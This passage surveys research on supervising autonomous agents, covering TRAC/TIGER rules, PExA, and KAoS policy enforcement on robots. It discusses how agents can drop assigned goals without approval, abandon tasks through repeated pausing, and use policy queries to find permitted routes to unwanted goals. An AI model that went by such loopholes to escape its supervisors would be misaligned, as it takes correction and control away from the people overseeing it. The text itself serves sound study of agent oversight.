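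Without the survey rule, killing and pausing the survey would both score 5, and the robot would have no reason to prefer pausing, which lets it resume the survey later. Even with the rule, the robot would kill the survey if it could not pause it, because 2 is still better than −2. At priority 3, "Do not drop surveys" is only a preference that the emergency rule can override. The supervisor would have to give the survey rule a priority above 5 to reverse this result.

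### When an interruption is worth it

An agent that dropped its work for every new task would finish very little, so Myers and Morley require that the benefit of following a rule outweigh the disruption it causes. They discuss three ways to judge this.

A programmer could write a function that weighs everything automatically, but it would have to compare quantities with no common scale, such as the urgency of a rescue and the trouble of unloading a truck. The agent could instead ask the supervisor every time, which is flexible, but in some settings conflicts may come up so often that the supervisor would be overwhelmed. Myers and Morley's third proposal combines the two, with policies settling the clear cases and the supervisor deciding the rest. In their example policy, an agent may change its ongoing work only if the new task has a higher priority than the old one and the recovery cost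 is below 0.5.

Under this proposal, the agent asks its supervisor when the policies don't give an answer, which is the opposite of TRAC's permissive default. This exception seems sensible because an interruption puts work at risk that somebody has already requested. If a supervisor forgets to cover a case, the agent also asks about it instead of doing something the supervisor didn't expect.

TIGER did not yet work this way. It used three fixed conditions, and considered a proactive plan only if it met all of them:

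1. The current task was not nearly complete, judging by a simple estimate of the time remaining.
2. The new task had at least as high a priority as the current one.
3. At least one strategy preference rule applied to the agent's situation and matched the proactive plan.

The village rescue would probably meet the conditions. The survey is only half done, though Myers and Morley give no figure for the cut-off. If the rescue's priority is based on the severity of the emergency, it is 8, compared with 5 for the survey. The emergency rule also matches both proactive plans. None of the conditions involves asking the supervisor. Myers and Morley intended to replace these conditions with policies like the one above.

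The third condition ties interruptions to the supervisor's instructions, but read literally, it is easy to meet. A rule that requires no features and prohibits only DropCurrent matches any plan that doesn't drop the survey, including one that pauses it to do something else. So "do not drop surveys" could, by itself, make it possible for the robot to interrupt one.

### Abandoning a goal without approval

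Suppose the emergency rule is the only strategy preference. Killing the survey and pausing it score the same, and the robot happens to kill it. It has abandoned a goal without anyone's approval, even though no rule mentions surveys. This could not have happened under the filter, because a rule could only narrow down the plans that were already applicable. Myers and Morley made the same rule more powerful by changing how agents interpret it.

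The rule covers only what the agent should take on, not what it may give up. One could still argue that the supervisor approved the step in advance by writing the rule, which is reasonable if the supervisor knows that most vehicles are busy and that a rescue will usually displace another task. But the Ops Manager, who may have requested the survey, might have had no part in writing the rule.

A permission requirement, such as the one Myers and Morley wrote for surveys with a priority above 3, could apply when a proactive plan would abandon a survey. A proactive plan is ranked like any other plan and carries the DropCurrent tag, so the check after the ranking should show that the survey would be dropped. This is an inference from the two designs, because the 2002 account of conflicts does not cover permission requirements or describe a proactive plan going through the check.

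However, the rule only works if it refers to the newer tag, DropCurrent, instead of Abandon. It also doesn't cover surveys with a priority of 3 or lower, so the robot could end one of these for any emergency of equal or higher priority without asking.

Pausing a task is harder to deal with, and a rule requiring permission to abandon tasks does not cover it. A paused survey is supposed to resume once the truck is free, but a second emergency may arrive during the first, and a third during the second. TIGER lets a new task interrupt one of equal priority, so each emergency could take the truck while the survey stays in the queue. If this continues until the survey is no longer useful, the agent has in effect abandoned it without ever choosing a plan tagged as abandoning a task. A permission requirement applies to one plan at a time, so the supervisor would need a rule about how long a task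 may wait to catch this.

Refusing permission can also lead the robot to choose a more drastic plan. In the worked example with Delay prohibited, pausing the survey scores 8, killing it scores 2 and the other two plans score −2. Suppose the robot needs the supervisor's permission to pause a survey but not to kill one. If the supervisor refuses because they want the survey to continue, the robot chooses its next-best plan, which is to kill the survey and go. A supervisor who writes a rule about a mild goal change should therefore also cover more drastic ones.

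### SPARK and later work on competing goals

SRI's later work moved from PRS to SPARK, the agent system used in its office assistant. Morley and Myers gave SPARK a precise formal semantics so that software could help validate, generate and repair an agent's procedures. Users could still direct an agent's behaviour through instructions that SRI's researchers now called "advice".

An office assistant has a milder version of the survey robot's problem, because its user may ask for more than time or money allows. *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, by Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, argues that filtering is often the wrong way to decide which goals to adopt. Many formal models keep the largest set of desired goals that meets requirements such as consistency. The paper argues that this puts too much emphasis on the agent's current goals, because the agent could instead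 change those goals, or the world, to make room for a new one. TIGER's proactive plans do this for a busy vehicle, and the paper proposes it for goals in general.

In their model, the agent compares the sets of beliefs, goals and intentions it could hold next. It can adopt, suspend, resume, modify or revoke a goal, and it looks for the best result given the user's advice and criteria such as cost, deadline and progress so far. The advice can be about these changes, as in "Refrain from dropping any intention that is more than 70% complete". The agent may go against advice at a penalty, and it might ask the user when no option is clearly best.

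Thangarajah and colleagues illustrate the model with a user who has $850 available. The assistant is already buying the user a laptop and arranging a trip to a conference and its workshops. The user then asks to attend a second conference, in Europe, which the remaining money won't cover. The user has also forbidden the assistant to drop any intention. The assistant decides to apply for a travel grant and cut the first trip down to the main conference. Changing that trip incurs a cancellation penalty, which the assistant ignores because its scoring in this example leaves out the cost of changing plans.

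The user's ban on dropping things did not cover modifying them. An agent that can change its goals in more ways has more options for accommodating a new request, but the user has more cases to think of. Thangarajah and colleagues propose the model without experiments, and they leave open whether it is practical for an agent to solve such an optimization problem while also reacting to events.

### What PExA left to its users

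The most developed descendant of TRAC was PExA (Project Execution Assistant), which SRI and several universities built as part of CALO, a large project to create an office assistant that learns. By 2007, PExA could help schedule meetings, plan a client's visit, register its user for a conference and pursue reimbursements. SPARK ran its task manager. As in TRAC, users could advise PExA on how to carry out a task and how much to decide alone.

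With the second kind, users could require PExA to get permission for an action, such as scheduling a meeting after five o'clock, or keep a choice for themselves, such as which flight to take. They could also have PExA consult them about which procedure to use, for instance when someone asked to cancel a staff meeting. Consulting users about procedures went beyond TRAC's formal definition of consultation.

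These examples concern how PExA carried out its work. Most of its goals needed no separate approval because the user had assigned them, but PExA could also receive tasks from other people's assistants and adopt some itself in anticipation of its user's needs. Its developers had explicitly programmed these self-adopted tasks and had not given it a general ability to decide when to step in. This limits the risk of an unwelcome goal more directly than requiring permission does, but the assistant can help only in ways its developers foresaw.

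TIGER's agents could give up an existing task for a new one without asking, but PExA let the user decide how to resolve a conflict between goals. In one scenario, a user named Helen asks to register for a conference but doesn't have enough money in her travel budget. PExA warns her and suggests cancelling another trip, postponing a laptop purchase or applying for a grant. Helen picks the grant. An office worker can usually spare a minute to answer, but someone directing a hurricane response may not be able to.

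The exception was teamwork, where PExA could ask a team member whether she would finish a task on time and give it to a colleague if she said no or did not reply soon enough. Reassigning a task because someone has not replied keeps a project moving, but it is risky if she is nearly done and only away from her desk.

Fifteen people tried early prototypes for a week, and their feedback helped refine the design. By 2007 the developers had also run informal studies of parts of the system but had not evaluated it comprehensively. PExA still only simulated purchases and conference registrations at that point.

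## KAoS: writing permissions and duties that software can check

TRAC's rules worked only if the agent ran the check and its programmers had tagged its plans correctly. The designers of KAoS, who began work in the mid-1990s, could not count on either, because they wanted people to be able to control agents that different programmers had built for different platforms, including buggy or malicious agents. Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues write in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services* that a policy should work without the agents' consent and even without their knowledge.

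Software outside an agent can enforce a rule only if it can determine from the agent's attempted actions that the rule applies. KAoS policies therefore describe classes of actions, and a component outside the agent's code, called the guard, checks each attempted action against them.

### Duties, permissions and what an agent can do

KAoS has four types of policy. The examples below apply them to the hurricane relief operation.

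| Type | Effect | Example (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorization | Permits a class of actions | Survey robots may accept survey tasks |
| Negative authorization | Forbids a class of actions | Survey robots may not cross the damaged bridge |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | A robot that hears of injured people must report it |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | Robots in the north valley need not report it |

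A robot in the north valley may still report injuries, because a waiver removes a duty without forbidding the action. KAoS has no policy type for approval, so a rule requiring sign-off has to combine the four existing types.

In *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) place the four types in a wider account of autonomy, which starts with three nested sets of actions. Potential actions are all those that the system's vocabulary describes. Possible actions are the potential actions that some agent could conceivably carry out in the current situation. An agent's performable actions are the possible actions that it can carry out itself, given its knowledge, skills and available resources.

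If a storm has grounded every aircraft, flying to the village is a potential action but not a possible one. Driving there may be possible, but it is not performable by a truck with an empty tank. Some actions are performable only jointly, such as moving a generator that needs two trucks.

Policies add two more sets, the permitted actions and the obligated actions. These depend on what people have decided, so they may not match what an agent can do. For example, a truck may have fuel but no permission to drive to the village, which a policy change can fix, or it may have permission but no fuel, which a policy change can't fix.

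Jung and colleagues want an agent's permissions to stay within what it is likely to achieve whenever its autonomy is adjusted. They also point out that duties use up resources. A robot that must keep a radio relay running has less battery power for a rescue, even if no rule forbids the rescue. Someone who wants to give an agent more options can grant it permissions, remove obstacles in its environment, supply outside help or cut its duties. In 2004 the group was still working on how software could decide when to make such changes, which became Kaa's task.

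The designers required the vocabulary to cover only the actions that matter for policy. This keeps the system manageable, but someone has to predict which actions will matter. For example, no one can write a policy about accepting a task until someone has defined it as an action.

### One policy, part by part

KAoS stores each policy as an instance in an ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary that defines classes of things, their properties and the relations between classes. It first used a language called DAML and then its successor, OWL, both designed to label web content so that programs could reason about it.

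*KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) gives a complete policy from a military scenario in which the fictional country of Arabello joins a coalition. The policy forbids members of Arabello's headquarters to communicate with outsiders without encryption. The table shows it beside an obligation for the survey robot.

| Part of the policy | Arabello's ban | Duty to report injuries (illustration) |
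|---|---|---|
| Type | Negative authorization | Positive obligation |
| Actor | Any member of Arabello's headquarters | Any survey robot |
| Controlled action class | Unencrypted communication | Sending a report |
| Context restriction | The destination is outside headquarters | The destination is the robot's supervisor |
| Trigger | None | The robot receives news of injured people |
| Priority | 1 | 5 |
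| Time stamp | When someone last updated the policy | When someone last updated the policy |
| Site of enforcement | The actor | The actor |

Most of a policy's content is in its controlled action class. KAoS usually builds a new class for each policy by starting with a general action and adding restrictions, including one on who performs it. For Arabello's ban, this class contains all unencrypted communications that a headquarters member sends to an outsider. KAoS checks a message by determining whether it belongs to that class.

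TRAC separated the agent's situation from the plan it was considering. KAoS instead treats the relevant parts of the situation as properties of the action, so a policy needs no separate if-then rule. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) note in *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* that restrictions on these properties can be arbitrarily complex. For example, a policy could cover robots of a certain type that are running on a certain computer and holding a certain resource.

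Only obligations have triggers, since a duty to act needs something to set it off. The trigger is a class of actions, which the ontology describes in the same way as the controlled action. The site of enforcement is where the check takes place. A ban on entering a depot could be enforced at the depot's gate or on each robot. Enforcing it on the robots is useful when the people writing the ban do not control the gate.

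OWL alone could not make one property of an action depend on another, so it could not express some useful policies, such as one that lets a robot ask for help only from members of its own team. The designers added role-value maps, which can test whether two properties have the same values or whether one contains all the values of the other.

Those tests would still not cover Myers and Morley's condition that an emergency's severity must exceed the priority of the agent's current task, because it requires comparing two values. A developer could work around this by having the application compare them and report the result as a property of the action, such as "more urgent than the current task".

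By 2008, KAoS policies could also depend on the current situation and on past events, which TRAC's permission requirements could not take into account. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*, give the example of denying access to anyone with two or more failed logins in the last five days. The same feature could help when a truck keeps pausing its survey for new emergencies. If pausing a task were an action in the ontology, a policy could forbid the truck to pause its survey more than twice a day.

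### Writing policies without seeing the code

Arabello's ban takes up about 40 lines of DAML, and the researchers never expected administrators to read or write them. They built an editor called KPAT (KAoS Policy Administration Tool), which generates the code from menu choices. After the administrator selects an actor, KPAT lists the actions that type of actor can perform. Selecting an action brings up its properties, and selecting a property brings up its possible values. For example, if the ontology defines the task types as survey, relay and rescue, an administrator can limit a robot to surveys by picking "survey" from that list.

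The menus prevent some mistakes that would be easy to make in code, such as restricting the destination of an action that has none. In the 2003 version, KPAT listed an action only if the system had an enforcer for it, meaning software that could intercept that action, so an administrator could not create a ban that nothing would enforce. But an administrator who saw no entry for goal changes might wrongly conclude that no robot could change its goals.

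By 2008 KPAT presented policies as English sentences with a set of choices for each blank. The basic form was "[Actor] is [constrained] to perform [controlled action] which has [any attributes]". The actor could be one robot, a whole class, or every member of a class except a named robot. These sentences are easier to check than OWL, but they can mislead if their terms are imprecise. For example, "Robot 3 is forbidden to accept rescue tasks" may block only one kind of message, even though it seems to keep Robot 3 away from rescues.

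### Defaults for each group of agents

KAoS groups agents into domains, which can stand for anything from an army headquarters to a temporary team. Domains can contain other domains, and an agent can belong to more than one if policy allows. Each domain has its own default modality: it either permits whatever no policy forbids or forbids whatever no policy permits. In 2003, Bradshaw and colleagues called the first kind of domain a "democracy" and the second a "tyranny". The 2008 version still called the second kind "tyrannical" but renamed the first "laissez-faire".

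A relief operation could therefore be permissive about ordinary vehicles and restrictive about those carrying dangerous chemicals. In TRAC, the permissive default applied to every agent. If an agent belongs to two domains with different defaults, its guard uses the default of the domain with the higher priority. Joining a new team may therefore change whether an agent is allowed to take actions that no rule covers.

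The default affects only actions that pass through an enforcer. If all messages pass through one, a tyrannical domain can stop a robot from sending an unfamiliar kind of message. But if no enforcer controls the motors, the robot can presumably drive anywhere, because nothing checks its movements against KAoS policies.

An enforcer may also lack some details of an action. If a robot tries to accept a task whose type the enforcer cannot read, KAoS applies any ban on accepting rescues, because the task might be a rescue. It does not apply a permission to accept surveys, because the task might not be a survey. Both rules favor refusal, and Uszok and colleagues left open, pending further experience, whether every application should use them.

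### When a goal shows up as an action

KAoS policies govern actions rather than goals because the system's designers did not assume that the regulating system could see an agent's goals. A BDI agent has explicit intentions that other software might inspect. An agent built another way may have no explicit intentions, and its manufacturer may not let anyone inspect it. Policies about actions can govern both kinds of agent.

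Jung and colleagues also argue in favor of writing constraints. They observe that most ontologies concerned with agent autonomy help generate plans for what an agent should do, while theirs limits what it may do. They quote the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who noted that aviation and nuclear regulators set very specific constraints but let companies choose how to comply. On this view, an operator who has forbidden robots to cross a weak bridge does not need to know why a robot would cross it.

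A difficulty arises when the operator does care why the agent acts. Driving to the village to inspect its road and driving there to rescue people involve the same movement, but the rescue may leave a survey unfinished. KAoS can govern such a change of goal only if the change involves an action the system can recognize.

Accepting a task is often such an action. Suppose a coordinator offers the rescue to several vehicles and gives the supplies to the first one that accepts. The acceptance is a message, so software outside the robot can intercept it. Developers can add their own action classes to the KAoS ontology, so they could define AcceptTask with properties for the task's type, priority and requester. A policy could then forbid surveying robots from accepting rescues, which is close to TRAC's rule about plans tagged Adopt.

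A change of role can also reveal a new goal. KAoS already decides whether an agent may join a domain. If the operators put all rescue vehicles in one domain and gave the supplies only to its members, a robot would have to join before it could take part. The operators could control who joined, and the policies for rescue vehicles would apply to the robot once it joined. The ontology also allows a group whose members share a goal, but a person or program still has to record that an agent has the goal before KAoS can use that information.

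Now suppose the survey robot picks up the village's radio call itself and sets off, without accepting anything from the coordinator or changing its role. KAoS detects only a robot driving along a road, so it allows every step if robots may use that road. The robot has also dropped its survey just by stopping, without performing any action called "abandon survey".

Ignoring an emergency, which had its own tag in TRAC, is even harder to detect. A KAoS ban has no action to match, because a truck that ignores a call continues what it was doing. An obligation to respond to emergencies would help, but software can detect a missing response only after the time to respond has passed.

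Operators can instead restrict actions that usually accompany the goal change. A rule forbidding surveying robots to leave their assigned areas would stop the trip to the village. But it would also stop a robot from leaving its area to get around a flooded road, and it would not prevent a rescue inside the area. The more closely such a rule matches the unwanted goal, the more the operators must already know about how the agent would pursue it.

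Refusing an action does not remove the intention behind it, either. If KAoS blocks the acceptance message, the robot may still intend to carry out the rescue and look for another way to do it. In TRAC, a refusal came before the agent had formed the intention.

A developer could combine the two approaches by having the agent report each goal before adopting it and having KAoS check the report as an action. KAoS policies could then cover goals just as well as TRAC's rules do. But KAoS would depend on the agent to report truthfully and wait for the answer, which its designers had tried to avoid. The combination would still improve on TRAC in one way, because an agent that failed to report a goal would remain subject to every policy about its movements and messages.

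### A sign-off rule in two parts

The following example, which does not come from the KAoS papers, expresses "Get approval before accepting a rescue task" as two policies:

1. **Negative authorization:** A survey robot may not accept a rescue task that lacks its supervisor's approval.
2. **Positive obligation:** When a survey robot receives a request for a rescue, it must ask its supervisor for approval.

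The first policy stops the robot from accepting the task until the supervisor approves. Alone, it would leave the robot waiting for an approval that nobody had requested. The second policy makes the robot request approval, but alone it would not stop the robot from accepting the task before the supervisor replied.

Something earlier than the attempted acceptance, such as the arrival of the request, has to trigger the duty to ask. In the procedure that Uszok and colleagues described in 2004, KAoS first finds the highest-ranking authorization policy that applies to an action and collects the resulting obligations only if that policy permits the action. The first policy forbids an unapproved acceptance, so attempting one would never produce the duty to ask.

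With this trigger, the robot asks about every rescue request it receives, including those it would have turned down. A TRAC agent asks only when the plan it prefers needs approval, so the KAoS supervisor may get more questions. The robot still would not ask about an injured person it found by itself, because nobody sent it a request. That case would need a second obligation with a different trigger, which would work only if the enforcer could detect the discovery.

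The policy must also check that the task named in the approval is the one the robot is accepting. Otherwise, the robot could use last week's approval for a trip to one village to travel to another today. A role-value map can express this check, but OWL alone could not. The robot also should not be able to create its own approval, so the enforcer would need to get the approval from the supervisor or from a record that the robot cannot alter.

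If the enforcer's description of the action doesn't include the approval, KAoS assumes that the ban applies, so a supervisor who never answers has in effect refused. This is safe for the survey but may not be safe for the people in the village.

In 2003, KAoS could have enforced only half of this rule. It could represent obligations and detect conflicts involving them, but it enforced only authorizations. Obligations are harder to enforce from outside because blocking other actions doesn't make an agent perform the required one.

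### Finding conflicts before an agent meets them

KAoS looks for conflicts when an administrator adds or changes a policy. It recognizes three types:

- **Permission against ban:** One policy permits an action and another forbids it, for example if all vehicles may accept relay tasks but team A may not.
- **Duty against waiver:** One policy requires an action and another waives the requirement, for example if all robots must report injuries but those in the north valley need not.
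- **Duty against ban:** One policy requires an action that another forbids, for example if a robot must go to every medical emergency but may not leave its survey area.

Two policies conflict if they have opposing types and some action could fall into both of their action classes. KAoS uses a theorem prover, a program that derives logical consequences, to test whether the classes overlap. Because the ontology records that a survey robot is a kind of vehicle, KAoS can detect a conflict between a permission for vehicles and a ban on survey robots even though the policies use different terms.

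Unlike TRAC, KAoS can warn the administrator of a policy conflict before an agent has to make a choice, while there is still time to consider which policy should prevail. It may also report a conflict that never arises in practice, because two classes can overlap even if no agent ever attempts an action that belongs to both.

Policies can be harmful in combination even when they are not of opposing types. Jung and colleagues describe one policy that bans the members of a domain from communicating with each other and another that bans them from communicating with outsiders. Both are bans, so they do not conflict, but together they prevent members from communicating with anyone. In 2004, the researchers hoped that later versions would detect such cases.

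Two duties can also cause trouble, even when neither policy forbids or waives what the other requires. If one policy obliges the robot to finish its survey by noon and another obliges it to go to the village immediately, it may be unable to do both. Myers and Morley handled this kind of competition between goals by scoring plans. Jung and colleagues recognized that earlier duties or a shortage of resources could make a policy impossible to carry out, and planned to have KAoS suggest which constraints to relax.

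### Which policy wins

When policies conflict, KAoS has to determine which one takes precedence. In 2003 and 2004 it favoured policies with higher numerical priorities and more recent updates. A policy without an assigned priority could inherit one from the person who wrote it or from the class of action it controlled.

Favouring recent policies suits operations where conditions change. If a supervisor closes a road at noon, an older permission to use it should not prevail. But the same principle could let a new permission written in haste override an older safety ban of equal priority. Administrators who wanted the ban to last would need to give it a higher priority.

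KAoS compares policies in pairs, so lower-ranking permissions cannot add up to override a higher-ranking ban, as they could under TRAC's scoring. This makes the effect of a new policy easier to predict, although the administrator still has to keep track of all the policies' priority numbers.

By 2008, the designers had found that people struggled to assign meaningful priorities. They were adding other ways to rank policies, such as by who authorized them, whether they permitted or forbade an action, and how specific they were. For example, a policy for one model of robot could take precedence over a policy for robots in general. An administrator could also change a policy's position by hand, for instance to rank a general safety policy above a more specific one.

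If the 2004 version could not determine precedence, the administrator could remove one of the policies or change its priority. They could also have KAoS split a policy into the part that conflicted and the part that did not, and rank the parts separately, though the splitting algorithm was still in development. The last option was harmonization, which rewrites the lower-ranking policy so that it no longer overlaps with the other.

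### Harmonization, with two teams and two tasks

Suppose a general permission lets teams A and B accept survey tasks and relay tasks. In a relay task, a team relays radio signals for other vehicles, which uses a lot of power, and team A's batteries are failing. The supervisor bans team A from accepting relay tasks and gives the ban a higher priority than the permission.

The permission covers all four combinations of {A, B} and {survey, relay}, while the ban covers one, {A} and {relay}. Harmonization removes this combination from the permission and keeps the other three. It does so one property at a time, starting with the actors.

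If L₁ and L₂ are the actors and tasks in the lower-ranking policy, and H₁ and H₂ are those in the higher-ranking one, the remainder is

(L₁ \ H₁) × L₂, together with (L₁ ∩ H₁) × (L₂ \ H₂).

The backslash means "except", ∩ means the overlap of two sets, and × means every combination of their members. For the two teams, this gives two new permissions:

1. {A, B} except {A} leaves {B}, so team B may accept survey and relay tasks.
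2. The overlap of {A, B} and {A} is {A}, and {survey, relay} except {relay} leaves {survey}, so team A may accept survey tasks.

The new permissions replace the old one, and the ban remains as the supervisor wrote it.

| | Survey tasks | Relay tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Team B | Permitted | Permitted |

The method works for any number of properties. Each new piece keeps the overlap in the properties already handled, takes the difference in the next one, and leaves the rest unchanged. A policy with n properties can therefore produce up to n pieces, and KAoS discards any that are empty.

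The outcome depends on precedence. If the general permission had outranked the ban, KAoS would have removed the permission's four combinations from the ban's single one, leaving nothing. The ban would have disappeared, and team A could have kept accepting relay tasks. The supervisor might have believed that the new ban was in force unless they read KPAT's notice of the result.

The new policies inherit the priority and time stamp of the one they replace. KAoS also keeps a link to the original, so it can restore the general permission if the supervisor lifts the ban after engineers replace the batteries.

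Bradshaw and colleagues report a more complicated case from the Arabello scenario. Arabello's headquarters had banned all communication with outsiders, but its administrators wanted their intelligence agent to send reports about enemy submarines to the coalition. They wrote a permission for this and ranked it above the ban. Harmonization turned the ban into three narrower ones. The first stopped every other headquarters member from communicating with outsiders, and the second stopped the intelligence agent from communicating with anyone outside the coalition. The third blocked the agent's messages to coalition members if the content failed a filter. KPAT showed the administrators the result for approval before KAoS sent the new policies to the enforcers.

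Harmonization changes what agents may attempt afterward. As in TRAC, a robot in team A that had already accepted a relay task would keep it, because the ban is on accepting such tasks. To stop the relay immediately, a supervisor would need a policy about an action the robot performs while relaying, such as forwarding a message.

By 2008, KAoS could keep overlapping policies of unequal rank without rewriting them, applying the higher-ranking one when an agent attempted an action. If the two policies had equal rank, KAoS rejected the new one and suggested how to resolve the conflict. The two teams would get the same result as with harmonization, but the administrator would see the original permission in the list and have to remember that the ban limited it.

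### Size and speed in 2003 and 2004

The basic ontology had 79 classes and 41 properties in 2003, and more than 100 classes and 60 properties by 2004. Developers added others for each application. Loading the basic ontology took less than 16 seconds on a 1.2 GHz Pentium III computer with 640 MB of memory.

Logical reasoning was slow enough at the time to be a concern. In the 2003 tests, KAoS detected and harmonized conflicts in a fraction of a second, but adding each new policy to the theorem prover typically took about ten times as long. By 2004, adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds, and querying the theorem prover took a few milliseconds. Uszok and colleagues reported that after they optimized the enforcers' queries, enforcers got answers in less than a millisecond on average.

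In tests with more than a thousand agents and hundreds of policies on a dozen or more platforms, KAoS could check a policy change for conflicts and distribute it in a few seconds. That would be fast enough to close a road during a relief operation, although a robot could cross a short bridge before the new policy reached it. The tests did not measure whether administrators wrote the policies they intended, or how often they overlooked a change of goal that the ontology could not describe.

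### Asking about the policies in advance

An agent need not attempt an action to find out whether it is allowed. KAoS offers what its designers call policy disclosure, a set of queries that people and software can use to explore the effects of policies. Jung and colleagues list five:

| Query | What it returns | In the relief operation (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Test Permission | Whether a described action is permitted | Whether the robot may accept the rescue |
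| Get Obligations | Which duties an action or event would create | Whether accepting would oblige it to notify the Ops Manager |
| Learn Options | Which actions are available, or what an incomplete action still needs | That accepting also needs a supervisor's approval |
| Make Compliant | Changes that would make a forbidden action permissible | That the robot may go if it takes another road |
| Get Consequences | What could follow from an action, to a chosen depth | What duties the robot would have after reaching the village |

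They were still investigating variants of the last query, since the number of possible consequences grows quickly with each further step.

These queries give KAoS some indirect influence over an agent's goals. A robot that learns it is not allowed to accept the rescue can rule it out before committing to it, so it will not leave its survey for a job that KAoS would block. The designers could make enforcement work without the agent's cooperation, but this influence depends on the agent choosing to ask and taking the answer into account.

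Uszok and colleagues connected KAoS to a planner called I-X in a scenario about rescuing an injured pilot from the sea. The planner selected a hospital and a vehicle, then submitted its plan to KAoS. One policy required someone to notify the coalition's commander after a successful rescue, so KAoS added that step to the plan and returned it. Another policy banned helicopters from the fictional country of Gao, and an enforcer removed them from the list of available resources.

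Checking a plan is less certain than checking an action because the planner may not have settled every detail. If the plan includes transport by helicopter but doesn't name the helicopter's owner, KAoS can determine only that the step might be permitted. The designers therefore also kept the checks during execution. The planner started with the goal of rescuing the pilot, so KAoS checked the planned steps of the rescue but not whether the planner should pursue that goal.

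The answers can reveal information that the policy writers want to keep private. Uszok and colleagues note that coalition members might not want Gao to learn that a policy filters out its helicopters. An agent could also use the answers to find a permitted route to an unwanted goal, since Make Compliant shows it what to change about an action without checking the action's purpose.

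## KAoS on robots: enforcing policies from outside the agent

Robot builders usually write limits such as maximum speeds into the robot's code, where only the developer is likely to find them. *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2006) describes how the IHMC group connected KAoS to real robots so that operators could read such limits and change them during a mission. The group's simplest example is a rule that a robot must beep before it moves, to warn anyone nearby.

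### From a command to a beep

In *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, Van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues follow this rule from the policy editor to the robot. Someone first defines Robot, Beep and Move in the ontology. An administrator then uses KPAT to write an obligation for robots to start beeping before they start moving. KPAT sends the policy to a directory service, which checks it for conflicts, converts it into a format that software can check quickly, and distributes it only to the guards responsible for robots.

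A guard that receives a policy about moving also needs an enforcer that can intercept moves on its robot. According to Uszok and colleagues, a guard without one looks for a suitable enforcer in a registry and creates it. Developers can add enforcers to the registry while the agents are running, so a group can start governing a new kind of action during an operation.

Suppose the operator now tells the robot to drive to a marker ten metres away.

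1. The command reaches the KAoS interface wrapped around the robot's control software, which intercepts it before it gets to the motors.
2. The enforcer describes the command in the ontology's terms. The description contains the robot's identity, the class of action (Move) and whatever properties the enforcer can supply, such as the destination.
3. The guard compares this description with the policies stored on the robot. If a policy forbids the move, the interface blocks it. If no authorization policy covers the move, the default modality of the robot's domain applies.
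4. If the robot may move, KAoS applies any obligations that the attempt triggers. Here the robot has to beep.
5. The interface releases the command. A thin layer of code translates it into the instructions that this model of robot uses, and the robot drives off.

Commands that no current policy applies to pass through without significant delay. Johnson and colleagues report that checking a command adds about ten milliseconds. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers a centimetre in that time, so the delay hardly matters when the robot is deciding whether to set off. Balancing and dodging moving obstacles require much tighter control, and the group did not recommend KAoS policies for them. A policy can still adjust a setting of the fast control system, such as the distance the robot keeps from obstacles.

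The guard uses policies stored on the robot, so it keeps working when the robot loses contact with the directory service, but those policies may go out of date. If a supervisor closes a bridge while the survey robot is out of radio range, the guard will still let the robot cross.

The beep also shows how KAoS had developed since 2003, when it could enforce bans but not duties. At that time, Uszok and colleagues expected to monitor whether an agent did its duty and respond afterwards, by trying to fix the problem, reducing the agent's permissions or reporting it to a reputation service. None of this would help a person standing in front of a silent robot. By 2006, an attempted move could trigger the warning in advance. (A robot with a broken beeper is a case for Kaa, the component that changes policies at run time.)

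### The picture that one robot could not take

Johnson and colleagues used the beep rule in a NASA project on teamwork between people and robots. In the scenario, an astronaut on a simulated Mars expedition asks one of two nearby robots to take his picture. The robot is too far away to take the picture, and a policy forbids it to move because of an earlier task.

No policy forbids taking the picture, so the robot begins the task. The task fails when the robot tries to drive into range and KAoS blocks the move. The robot must then notify the astronaut and, after checking that the astronaut agrees, try to delegate the picture to another robot with the necessary abilities. The second robot takes over, and its attempt to move triggers the beep.

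The robots needed only basic abilities to move, beep and take pictures. Policies written by the operator handled the notification, the delegation and the request for approval. An operator could therefore apply the same teamwork rules to robots from different manufacturers without changing the robots' programs.

Delegating the picture transfers a task, which is one of the goal changes that TRAC could govern. KAoS could govern it too, because a robot has to communicate with another one to hand over a task. The ban on moving controlled goals much less effectively. It was apparently meant to protect the robot's earlier task, but if the astronaut had been within range of the camera, the robot could have taken the picture without moving. None of the policies in the scenario would then have made it ask whether the earlier task could wait.

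The obligation to delegate also gave the robot a new goal. The operator had decided beforehand what the robot should do after a failure, and left only the final approval to the astronaut. A TRAC agent would have chosen the goal itself from a set of options.

### Four robots looking for a lane

In a project for the US Office of Naval Research, one person supervised four robots searching for a clear lane of approach before an amphibious landing. The supervisor communicated with them through a system that combined speech with other forms of input, and the robots divided the search among themselves.

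Policies limited several decisions the robots could otherwise have made alone. A robot that found an object but could not classify it well enough had to get help. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could relax this policy after gaining confidence in the robots' classifications. Other policies determined whether a robot could change roles, which comes close to governing its goals.

The closest match to a permission requirement was a policy that required the supervisor's approval before the radio network software could move some of the robots to restore lost contact. All four robots started out searching for a lane, and a robot that suddenly left its search might alarm the supervisor or harm the mission.

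Here, a change of task required approval. This was easier to enforce because the network software proposed the move. That software was separate from the robot's own reasoning, so KAoS had a request to check and not just a movement.

Asking for approval during a communications failure is also awkward, because the failure may have cut off the supervisor. *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) describes a different arrangement for a later exercise, in which two people and five robots searched a Navy pier for an intruder. If a robot moved out of range, the network software could oblige an available robot to move, provided that robot was authorized to serve as part of the network. The paper doesn't mention approval for each move. Standing authorization is faster and doesn't depend on reaching anyone, but somebody has to decide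 in advance which robots the search can spare.

In the lane-clearing demonstration, the experimenters also put a new policy into force while the robots were operating. Once the robots had found a lane, the scenario called for a staging area for the landing craft. The policy banned returning robots from that area for safety, and they drove around it.

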